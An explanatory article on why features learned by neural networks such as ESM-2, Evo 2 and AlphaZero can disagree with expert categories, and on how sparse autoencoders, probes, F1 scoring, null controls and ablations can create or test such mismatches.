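# When a model's learned features disagree with expert categories: error or discovery?

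## What are learned features, and how can they disagree with expert categories?

One pattern inside ESM-2, a neural network trained on protein sequences, responds to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that biologists know well. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found that the pattern also responded strongly to a protein with no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database. Another database, InterPro, records the motif in that protein, so Swiss-Prot was most likely missing the label.

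A pattern of this kind is a learned feature, which is something inside a network, usually a direction in its activations, that responds to some property of the input. "Nudix box" is an expert category, a class that specialists in a field have named and use. The labels in Swiss-Prot are annotations, which people or programs have attached to the data according to such categories. A mismatch occurs when a feature's activations do not correspond to the annotations for any expert category. Mismatches occur in networks for chess, proteins, genomes and medical images. They are hard to interpret because a feature that fires where the label is absent can mean that the network is wrong or that the experts have missed something, but often means neither.

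### How a network comes to have features

Engineers choose a network's task but don't specify the features it learns. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. ESM-2's task is to fill in hidden amino acids. If the sequence around a gap looks like a Nudix box, fewer amino acids are plausible there, so a network that responds differently to Nudix boxes will predict better, and training pushes the weights toward that response. The learned features can be surprisingly abstract. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a model that processes only DNA letters yet has features for the coils and sheets into which proteins fold.

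A model learns a pattern because it helps with the training task. Biologists and doctors name things for other reasons, so we should expect some disagreement between learned features and expert categories.

For each input, a layer of the network produces a list of *n* numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point **x** in a space with *n* dimensions. Each number belongs to one neuron, and most neurons don't stand for just one thing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes single neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look at directions in this space. A direction **v** is a fixed mixture of neurons, and the strength of its feature on an input is the projection **v**·**x**, calculated by multiplying each activation by the matching number in **v** and adding the results. With two neurons,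 activations of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to encode many more features than they have dimensions, which makes their neurons look muddled. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates the strong claim that every feature is a direction from the weak claim that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong claim. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. A tool that looks only for directions could easily return such a circle as several odd fragments.

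Even specialists use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called features: single neurons, directions, the entries of a learned dictionary, and the parts of a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that not only responds to the input but is also causally relevant, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the model does. Many of the features that researchers compare with expert categories have never been tested for this.

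### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether a labelled concept is readable from them. A linear probe computes *ŷ* = *g*(*W***x** + *b*), where **x** is the vector of activations, *W* and *b* are learned from labelled examples, and *g* converts the result into the predicted label *ŷ*. High accuracy on new examples is evidence that the information is present, but it does not show that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later layers.

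A probe can also only find what somebody thought to label. Lee and colleagues recount an example from a network trained on records of Othello games. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The network did represent the board as directions, but the first labels did not match them, and the low accuracy could have been mistaken for evidence that no such directions existed.

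A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, which rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁(**x**)**d**₁ + *f*₂(**x**)**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ(**x**)**d**ₘ

Here **x** is the activation vector for one piece of input, such as one amino acid in a protein sequence. Each **d**ᵢ is a direction in the same space, and the *m* directions together form the dictionary. The number *f*ᵢ(**x**) is zero or positive and gives the strength of feature *i* on this input. The offset **b** is the same for every input. In Simon and Zou's work, **x** had 320 numbers and the dictionary had 10,240 directions.

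With so many directions in so small a space, there are endless ways to write the same **x**. Training settles on one by minimising

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ*(*f*₁(**x**) + … + *f*ₘ(**x**))

averaged over many inputs, where **x̂** is the right-hand side of the first formula. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the *f*ᵢ to zero, and the researcher picks *λ* to set the trade-off between them. So an SAE contains a bet, namely that the sparse description is the right one.

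A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a numbered list of features without names. To find out what feature 939 responds to, researchers look for what its most activating inputs have in common, or measure its overlap with annotations. Expert categories enter only at this step, which is why Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, prefer SAEs to probes for exploration. A probe cannot find a body marking that separates two subspecies if no one has catalogued it. Their experiments recovered only known categories and traits, which they withheld from SAE training, and they leave the discovery of unknown ones to future work. Naming features is also less reliable than the best-known examples suggest. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that those examples may not be typical, and that many other features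 are hard to describe in familiar terms.

### Why expert categories are incomplete

Experts create categories for practical purposes. A tumour grade helps a doctor judge how aggressive a cancer is, so tumours with the same grade can differ in ways that don't affect that judgement. Chess players talk about forks and pins because those words make positions quicker to discuss. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, note that words stay in use when they are general enough to reuse and specific enough to inform. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, for example. Experts may therefore have noticed a pattern but left it unnamed because a name wouldn't have been useful.

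Others lack a name because identifying them is slow work. To establish a protein motif by experiment, biologists first have to find regions that share a function and then align them to extract the common sequence. As of 2025 the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database held only about 350 curated motifs, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. Experts also revise their categories as new kinds of data arrive, so any list of them is provisional. In 2016 the World Health Organization added genetic markers to its classification of brain tumours, which had relied mainly on how the tissue looked under a microscope.

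Mismatches are normal when a model has many more features than there are expert categories. Simon and Zou compared their features with 433 Swiss-Prot categories, but a single layer had 10,240 features, so a one-to-one match was impossible. The categories provided labels for fewer than a fifth of the features.

### Four forms of mismatch

A hypothetical network learns from photographs of skin in which dermatologists have labelled each spot as a mole, a freckle or a melanoma (a skin cancer).

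- A feature that fires only on moles with a hair growing out of them is finer than the category "mole".
- A feature that fires on every dark spot, whatever its label, is coarser than any of the three.
- A feature that fires on bluish spots picks out some moles and some melanomas and passes over the rest of both, so it cuts across the categories.
- A feature that fires on patches of unmarked skin where the creases run parallel matches none of them.

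Let *F* be the set of places where the feature fires and *C* the set of places with a given label. If the feature is finer than the category, *F* lies inside *C*. If it is coarser, *F* contains all of *C* and other places too. A cross-cutting *F* includes parts of several categories but not the whole of any, and an unmatched *F* overlaps with no category more than chance would predict.

A real feature can disagree with its category in more than one way. The Nudix feature is finer than its category because it fires on one amino acid of a longer motif, but it also fires on a protein outside the labelled set. The form of disagreement also depends on which labels the experts chose. If the dermatologists had included a label for blue pigment, the third feature might have matched it perfectly. The form is also little help in deciding whether the model or the experts are right, since a bluish tinge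 could come from pigment deep in the skin or from the lighting in one clinic.

### Six explanations

That bluish-spot feature could have arisen in at least six ways. The last two columns of the table separate whether a feature is real from whether it is new, which enthusiastic write-ups tend to confuse.

| Explanation | What would have happened with the bluish spots | Real? | New to experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
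| Fault in the model | Training fixed on noise in a few photographs, and the feature makes predictions worse | No | No |
| Contaminated or confounded data | The clinic that sent most of the melanomas used a bluish lamp | Only in that dataset | No |
| Artefact of the extraction method | The network has no such feature; the SAE assembled it from pieces of others | No | No |
| Missing annotation | "Blue pigment" was on the list, but the labellers skipped it on many photographs | Yes | No, though the missing labels are |
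| Known elsewhere under another name | Pathologists have a term for this pigment that the dermatologists' list left out | Yes | No |
| New concept | The tinge is a useful sign of something, and no expert had named or used it | Yes | Yes |

The feature in the second row is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data for a reason that does not hold where doctors will use the model. A shortcut can appear to work very well until doctors use the model in a hospital with different lamps.

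The third row, an extraction artefact, is a mistake about the network itself rather than about skin. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies to neural networks a distinction philosophers make between the vehicle of a representation, the internal pattern that does the representing, and its content, what the pattern is about. An extraction artefact is a mistake about the vehicle. Barez and colleagues review several ways in which SAEs produce such mistakes. A larger dictionary may split a single feature into narrower ones, so that "bank" becomes "investment bank" and "river bank" or, less helpfully, a set of detectors for the bare word. In absorption, a general feature stops firing where a specific one has taken over part of its direction. For example, a feature for words starting with S stays off for "short" because a separate "short" feature fires instead, leaving a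 gap that someone checking the first feature against a list of S-words couldn't explain.

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features, although common and clear-cut features tend to reappear. Barez and colleagues recommend treating any dictionary of features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. A single feature from a single run is therefore weak evidence of a discovery.

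The explanations can also combine. An SAE may split a real sign of disease into fragments that look meaningless individually, and a network may represent a true pattern and a shortcut with the same direction.

### What humans represent and what machines represent

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures the wider situation as two overlapping circles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which Kim co-authored, reproduces the diagram. One circle, H, contains what humans represent, and the other, M, contains what a machine represents. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both represent, H − M is what only humans represent, and M − H is what only the machine represents. The paper uses "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably here, so the diagram is a rough map rather than a measurement. Schut and colleagues object that most interpretability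 research has tried to fit all of M into the overlap.

Kim (2023), in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, illustrates why M − H is hard to reach with the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment between liking and love that only grows with time. Understanding the word properly requires learning a good deal about Korean culture. Kim's example from machines is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which Go players still discuss. But Kim also expects the unwelcome surprises in machine behaviour to come from M − H. A pattern that only the machine has may be an insight or a blunder, and we can't tell which from its place on the diagram.

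In practice, researchers compare a network with a set of annotations, which covers only a small part of H, or what experts know. If they relied on Swiss-Prot alone, they would place the unlabelled Nudix protein in M − H, but it belongs in the overlap because biologists named the motif long ago. Patterns known elsewhere under another name also belong in the overlap. An extraction artefact belongs in neither circle, since the network does not represent it either.

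Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts humans and machines seem to share would prove different on careful inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI language model whose activation tracked the positive or negative tone of film reviews reasonably well. They would rather give the machine's version a separate name, "sentiment" with a subscript M, because it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out.

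## How is a mismatch measured, and when does the measuring method create it?

Whether a feature disagrees with a category depends partly on how researchers compare the two. A feature gives every amino acid a number, while an annotation gives it only a yes or a no. So researchers choose an activation threshold and treat the feature as "on" wherever its strength is above it. An amino acid is a true positive (TP) if the feature is on and the label is there, a false positive (FP) if the feature is on without the label, and a false negative (FN) if the label is there and the feature is off. Three scores follow:

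precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fall on labelled amino acids. Recall is the share of labelled amino acids that the feature fires on. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a feature that fires everywhere has perfect recall but still scores badly for any rare category.

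Simon and Zou rescaled each feature so that its strongest activation across 50,000 proteins was 1. They tried activation thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, kept whichever gave the best F1 for a given category, and counted an F1 above 0.5 as a match. The 0.5 cutoff is only a convention. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, which scores features of the DNA model Evo 2, instead reports how many comparisons exceed 0.7.

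### A mismatch that came from the metric

Tyrosine recombinases are enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Swiss-Prot labels the whole recombinase domain, a working section of the protein that runs to hundreds of amino acids. Simon and Zou's feature f/7653 fires on just two positions in it, both of which evolution has kept nearly unchanged. It fires nowhere else, so its precision is 1.0. But it "misses" all the other amino acids in the domain, so its recall is 0.011, and

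F1 = 2 × 1.0 × 0.011 / (1.0 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02

The feature picked out all 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, yet by that score it is almost unrelated to them.

Simon and Zou fixed this by redefining recall. In their domain-adjusted version, a domain counts as found if the feature fires on at least one amino acid inside it, and recall is the share of domains found. For feature f/7653, all 45 domains count as found, so its recall and F1 both rise to 1.0, even though the network, the feature and the database are unchanged.

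The drawback of this adjustment is that a feature can easily hit a long domain by chance. A feature that fires at random on 1% of amino acids has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of firing at least once in a domain of 200 amino acids. Low precision normally rules out such a feature, since most of its firings fall outside the category. But if the category covered half of all the amino acids in the sample, the feature would have an F1 of about 0.63 and would count as a match.

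*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) found that when a label is coarse, describing only the whole protein, chance alone gives a median F1 of about 0.5. Readers therefore can't tell whether an F1 of 0.5 is impressive or worthless unless the researchers also report the chance score.

Domain adjustment also doesn't help when a feature is broader than the category it is matched to. Simon and Zou describe three features that all matched the label for one family of barrel-shaped proteins, the TonB-dependent receptors. One scored 0.998, while the other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 because they also fired on barrels from other families. Those two may be good detectors of barrels in general, even though their scores make them look mediocre at detecting the receptors.

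The choice of categories affects the measured mismatch at least as much as the formula does. Setlur and colleagues studied the same small version of ESM-2 as Simon and Zou, with dictionaries of the same size, but added to the database labels recurring sequence patterns, positions in the protein, and 44 descriptors of each amino acid's surroundings, mostly the local shape of the protein's backbone. In layer 4, 93.5% of features were significantly associated with at least one category, whereas fewer than a fifth had been labelled using Swiss-Prot categories.

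The apparent large drop in mismatches is hard to interpret because the two studies used very different criteria for a match. Simon and Zou required an F1 above 0.5, while Setlur and colleagues required only an association stronger than chance. Setlur and colleagues warn that such an association is little evidence of how well the descriptors predict where a feature fires. A typical feature is active on about 1% of a protein's amino acids, so a predictor can be far better than chance and still be poor. The protein shapes also came from AlphaFold, another neural network, so some of what the features were compared against was itself predicted. The often-quoted share of features that "match nothing" therefore depends heavily on the labels and the criterion for a match.

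### Chance matches

Simon and Zou's method scores each combination of 10,240 features, 433 categories and five thresholds, which gives about 22 million scores for a single layer. If one score in a million were high by chance, the layer would produce about 22 spurious matches.

To guard against this, they dropped categories with too few examples and split their proteins into two halves of 25,000. They chose matches on one half and counted only those that also passed on the other, since a chance match is unlikely to recur in new data. But random splits work poorly for proteins because the databases contain many near-copies produced by evolution. A feature that fits one protein family by accident can pass on both halves if the second contains that family's relatives. Setlur and colleagues reduced this problem by taking at most one protein from each cluster of similar sequences.

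Shuffling gives a more direct estimate of how well a feature would score by chance. Setlur and colleagues shuffled the positions where a feature was on within each protein and recomputed the score, 100 times per feature. They then used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings among those accepted to 5%.

The best of thousands of features will look good even by chance, so a researcher who reports only that feature should compare it with the best feature found after shuffling the labels. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes this comparison. Its best feature differed in average activation between two sets of inputs by 31.55. The researchers then shuffled the labels 200 times and picked the best feature again each time. The difference for those features averaged 1.43 and never came close to 31.55.

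The danger is greatest when a search starts from the category. Mukherjee describes how the Evo 2 team looked for features of protein-coding DNA. They averaged the SAE's activations over coding DNA, subtracted the average over non-coding DNA, and kept the ten or so of the 32,768 features with the largest difference. This method would return ten features for any division of the DNA, even a meaningless one, so the F1 check that the team ran afterwards is essential.

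Medical data add even more comparisons. *Glyph* (2026), which searches for links between SAE features and clinical outcomes, required a *p*-value below 8.28 × 10⁻⁸ at its discovery site. If the starting level was the usual 5%, that implies about 600,000 comparisons. It then re-tested the links that passed at two outside sites without retraining the SAE, which is a harder test than using new patients from the original site.

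Another approach compares each feature with a decoy. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) took the 512 most active features from a layer of a small language model and built a "knockoff" of each. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label, which in this study was whether a film review was positive. A feature passes only if a classifier relies on it clearly more than on its knockoff. With the threshold set to allow 10% false discoveries, 129 of the 512 features passed.

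Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which goes much too far. A feature for commas may be real but have no bearing on whether a reviewer liked the film. Failing to match one category, even in a rigorous test, is not evidence that a feature is junk.

None of these methods catches a systematic error. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) deals with stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, which the researchers cut from longer sequences. Some features fired mainly at the cut ends. They would have done the same on held-out data, because those sequences were cut the same way. The researchers threw out any feature that peaked within two amino acids of an end in at least half of its firings.

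### Features from networks that learned nothing

A feature can pass all of these tests without reflecting anything the model learned in training. To check for this, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, which destroys what the network has learned but keeps its structure. They then trained new SAEs on the scrambled network and scored them the same way. None of the new features matched any of the complex biological categories, but hundreds matched single amino acids.

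A scrambled network still receives a different input for each amino acid, and traces of that difference remain in its activations, where an SAE can pick them up. A feature with a near-perfect F1 for glycine, one of the amino acids, is therefore no evidence that ESM-2 learned anything, whereas a feature for a recombinase domain is. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), a study of the protein-folding network ESMFold, uses a related check when labelling features. It records how concentrated each feature's activations are on a single type of amino acid, to separate features that only detect that amino acid from features that represent something more.

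The same control gave more worrying results for language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on versions of Pythia with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then tried to use it to identify where in a text the feature fired. In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the network random noise in place of consistent word inputs, so the test measures something other than learning.

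Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens (words or pieces of words) at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens.

The test probably explains the contrast with proteins. "Fires on the word *coffee*" is easy to verify, and even an untrained network can have such a feature. No single amino acid marks out a recombinase domain, so a scrambled protein network can't pass the test by reproducing its input. Chess seems closer to proteins. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better with trained networks than with random ones.

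Another test randomizes parts of the SAE instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed parts of SAEs at random values, or kept them near those values, and compared them with ordinary SAEs on the same language models. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72.

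These results are a bit less damning than they sound. In the version that stayed near its random start, each direction only needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could change during training. That is quite a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions. And in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a learned dictionary clearly beat a random one of the same width on biomedical matching tasks, where the random one did worse than no dictionary.

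To test whether SAEs find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations with a known ground truth, a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the model or on disputed labels. They mixed 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions appearing far more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but the directions they recovered were almost entirely the common ones.

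If real networks resemble this toy model, an SAE will miss most of the uncommon patterns a network represents and instead learn directions that reconstruct well but correspond to nothing in particular. Comparing those directions with expert categories would produce many mismatches, none of them informative.

### Features that change between runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each with 131,000 features, on the language model Llama 3 8B from different random starts. They report that the SAEs shared only 30% of their features.

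The other 70% may not all have been noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, changing only the random start. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs, but many features came back nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did.

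Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Unstable features were also shallower. Automatic descriptions of them used the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Yet the unstable features, taken together, occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that SAEs often represent the same group of related directions with different axes in each run, much as two surveyors can lay different axes on the same field. An individual axis then has no meaning of its own, so there is little point in asking which expert category it matches. The group might match one, but a feature-by-feature comparison would never find it.

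Whether a feature "came back" depends on what counts as the same feature. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three definitions: two features may point in the same direction, fire on the same inputs, or have the same effect on the model's output. The paper proves that two features can share a direction and never fire together, or always fire together and point at right angles, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Gerasimov and colleagues matched features by direction, which does not by itself show whether a returning feature fires on the same proteins or words.

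### One category spread over several features

Suppose an SAE splits a category into *k* equal parts and gives each part its own feature. Every feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/*k*, so its F1 is 2/(*k* + 1). With two parts, F1 is 0.67, which passes Simon and Zou's threshold. With three it is exactly 0.5, which doesn't, and with four it is 0.4. So with three or more parts, no feature counts as a match, even though together the features cover the category perfectly. Domain-adjusted recall doesn't help if each feature fires on different proteins, because each feature then misses most of the domains entirely.

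Splitting also distorts comparisons between runs. Suvorikova and colleagues work out an idealised case in which one SAE has a single feature and another has *k* equal fragments of it, all pointing the same way. Every fragment is identical to the original when compared by direction, but its similarity is only 1/√*k* when compared by firing pattern, or 0.5 for four fragments.

A dictionary may have features for the specific cases of a category but none for the category itself. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with one feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation. The problem is worse in larger dictionaries, and researchers choose the size. Simon and Zou's dictionaries had 32 times as many features as the model had activations. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary for a far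 larger protein model, with 6.4 times as many features as that model has activations. A difference in their rates of unmatched features therefore doesn't show that the two models learned different things.

Absorption is more misleading than splitting because the gap it leaves in a general feature can look like a discovery. For example, a feature might fire on every kinase (a large class of enzymes) except those in one family, because a separate feature fires for that family instead. The gap would only reflect the SAE's training, which rewards using few features at once, but a biologist might reasonably suspect that the network had learned something unusual about the family. Looking at the inputs that activate the general feature most wouldn't reveal the problem, since those would all be kinases.

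*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a test for absorption that trains a probe on the category and collects the cases that the probe gets right but the main feature misses. If another feature is active in those cases and points in much the same direction as the probe, it has probably absorbed them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in language models, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. The review cautions that these rates depend on three hand-set thresholds, and that no one has reported how often the test gives a false positive.

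### A study of tests that accept too much

Some tests are so easy that almost any feature passes. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined networks trained on the gene activity of single cells and found that 95–98.5% of unannotated features belonged to the same co-activation groups as annotated ones. This is weak evidence that the unannotated features mean something biological, because each layer had only 6 to 12 groups, and these contained nearly all the features. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

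*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) turns this concern into three measurements of a test:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty candidates that the test accepts. It should be near 0.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that it accepts. It should be near 1.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that also pass an independent test of what the claim implies.

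A physics example shows why the null rate matters. Researchers who simplify a complicated system usually require the simplified variables to predict their own future. One study tested a "simplification" that replaces every state of the system with zero. It predicts its own future perfectly, because that future is also zero, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

The experiment on SAE features used two layers from each of two sizes of Pythia language model. The researchers named each feature after the token with the highest enrichment, meaning how often the token came next when the feature fired, relative to how common it was overall. A feature passed if this enrichment was greater than 4. To check for false passes, they also tested four nulls in each layer: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its numbers scrambled, a real direction with heavy noise added, and a feature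 that almost never fired. All 16 nulls failed the test.

No null had an enrichment above 1.2, while the real features behind the noisy versions had enrichments of 137 to 187. The researchers acknowledge that almost any threshold would have separated them.

The consequence test was an ablation. For each layer they took the 150 most enriched features, subtracted each feature's contribution from the model's activations in turn, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. If a feature really serves the token *C* it is named after, predictions of *C* should suffer more than other predictions. The score was

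*S* = (Δ*L*_C − Δ*L*_other) / SE

where Δ*L*_C is the increase in prediction error where *C* comes next, Δ*L*_other is the increase everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature had support if *S* was above 1.96 and the error on *C* had increased. Each one also had three controls, which fired about as often and as strongly but had a different top token. The naming and the ablation used separate texts.

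Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and a suitable control. The ablation supported 45% of these features, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The share supported ranged from 24% in one layer to 58% in another. Enrichment is therefore evidence about what a feature does, but it was wrong or unconfirmed for more than half of the features tested.

Of the excluded features, 191 could not be tested because their tokens appeared too rarely in the final set of texts. Among these, 118 shared a single token, the "send" in "Townsend", and every occurrence of it in the texts used for naming came from one article. A single article can therefore place a feature among the most enriched in a model. If the untestable features count as failures, the consequence rate drops to 0.31.

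An ablation can also fail because the test is weak, so the researchers tried it on directions that should affect the chosen token by construction. In the smaller Pythia model, it detected 90% of them, and enriched features there had a rate of 0.40. In the larger model, this check often failed, so it doesn't validate the ablation results there. The researchers also did the reverse, switching features on where they were normally silent. This supported 0.65 of the 405 features, but there were no matched controls. Neither intervention supported 0.30 of the features.

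The researchers wrote their analysis plan before the first run with matched controls, which gave 0.46 against 0.07, but they made seven changes after seeing that result. The large gap doesn't depend on those changes because it was there from the start, though the very low rate for controls partly does.

None of these rates applies to protein features. The study did test ESM-2, but there it tested whether a proposed map between the activations of two ESM-2 models of different sizes was correct. A standard similarity score was the same for a randomly rotated map as for the real one, because the score compares the two sets of activations and doesn't depend on the map between them. With that score, the descriptive test accepted 12 of 15 null maps. The researchers then added an intervention in which they changed one model's activations, carried the change through the map, and checked whether both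 models' predictions shifted alike. The combined test rejected all 15 null maps and accepted all the known genuine ones. It is still unknown how often a protein feature with a high F1 would survive a specific ablation, and the 0.45 rate should not be used as an estimate.

### What an ablation can establish

Ablation and its reverse, steering, test whether a model uses a feature and for what. Simon and Zou studied features that fire on every third amino acid in collagen-like proteins, where glycine recurs at that interval. When they boosted these features on one glycine, ESM-2 became more confident that another glycine would come three places later. Boosting features for glycine in general had no such effect. Setlur and colleagues removed features that they had linked to local shapes and saw the expected shift in ESM-2's predictions of which amino acids touch in the folded protein. Both experiments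 show what affects ESM-2's predictions, but they don't test how the proteins themselves fold.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because a network may have several features that do the same job, so that removing one does little damage. A positive result can also mislead. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that intervening on a single feature often changes several behaviours, and that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one.

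Even a clear result doesn't establish how to label the feature. The same paper describes a hypothetical translation model in whose training data all doctors are male and no other men appear. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words. Removing it would confirm that it affects this choice, but the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no experiment on similar data could distinguish the two. That would require testing the model on a female doctor or a man who isn't a doctor.

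An ablation also cannot distinguish a discovery from a shortcut. Suppose the bluish-spot feature in the hypothetical skin network came from one clinic's lamp. The network relies on that feature to recognise melanomas, so removing it would damage exactly those predictions, and the feature would pass with an excellent score. It would score just as well if the blue came from a pigment that signals disease. To find out which it is, someone has to photograph the same spots under a different lamp.

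## Did AlphaZero hold chess concepts that grandmasters lacked?

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, yet it came to represent many of the concepts that chess players use. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that this makes AlphaZero an unusually clean test case, because it can't have learned those concepts from human data.

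In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained linear probes to recover 116 concepts that they had programmed, such as whether a player still has both bishops, along with the components of the score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives a position. The probes did badly while AlphaZero's weights were still random. For many concepts they improved sharply after AlphaZero had trained for about 32,000 steps, so they were picking up something it had learned.

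Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, it rated 12 as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the two programs divide the work between search and scoring differently. Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange is over, so its scoring function doesn't need to account for a queen about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for some of the moves still to come. If that is right, the mismatch reflects a difference in design rather than an error or a discovery.

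Human concepts explained the later layers less well. The probes' accuracy typically stopped rising after about the tenth of the network's 20 main blocks, and for some concepts it fell. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations into recurring patterns without labels, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. The later layers were therefore the obvious place to look for concepts that people lacked.

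### From a chosen line to a vector

A largely overlapping team, Schut and colleagues, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero held and grandmasters lacked. They posted a preprint in 2023, and the journal PNAS published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

AlphaZero chooses its moves using a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search that plays out possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that the preferred line often has more of some concept than the rejected lines, and looked for the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to that concept.

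The researchers selected positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger one should score about 61% of the points against the weaker. The researchers wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, when it was already very strong.

For each starting position they then solved this problem:

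minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v**·**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the list of activations *t* moves into the preferred line, **z**ₜ⁻ is the corresponding list for a rejected line, and **v** is the concept vector. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in **v**. The solution is a sparse vector, mostly zeros, that ranks the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step. An all-zero **v** satisfies the inequalities as written, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum gap.

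Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with activations of (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 2) on the rejected one, and the required gap was 1. The vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, −1) both achieve that gap, but the method would return the first because its absolute values add up to 0.5, while those of the second add up to 1.

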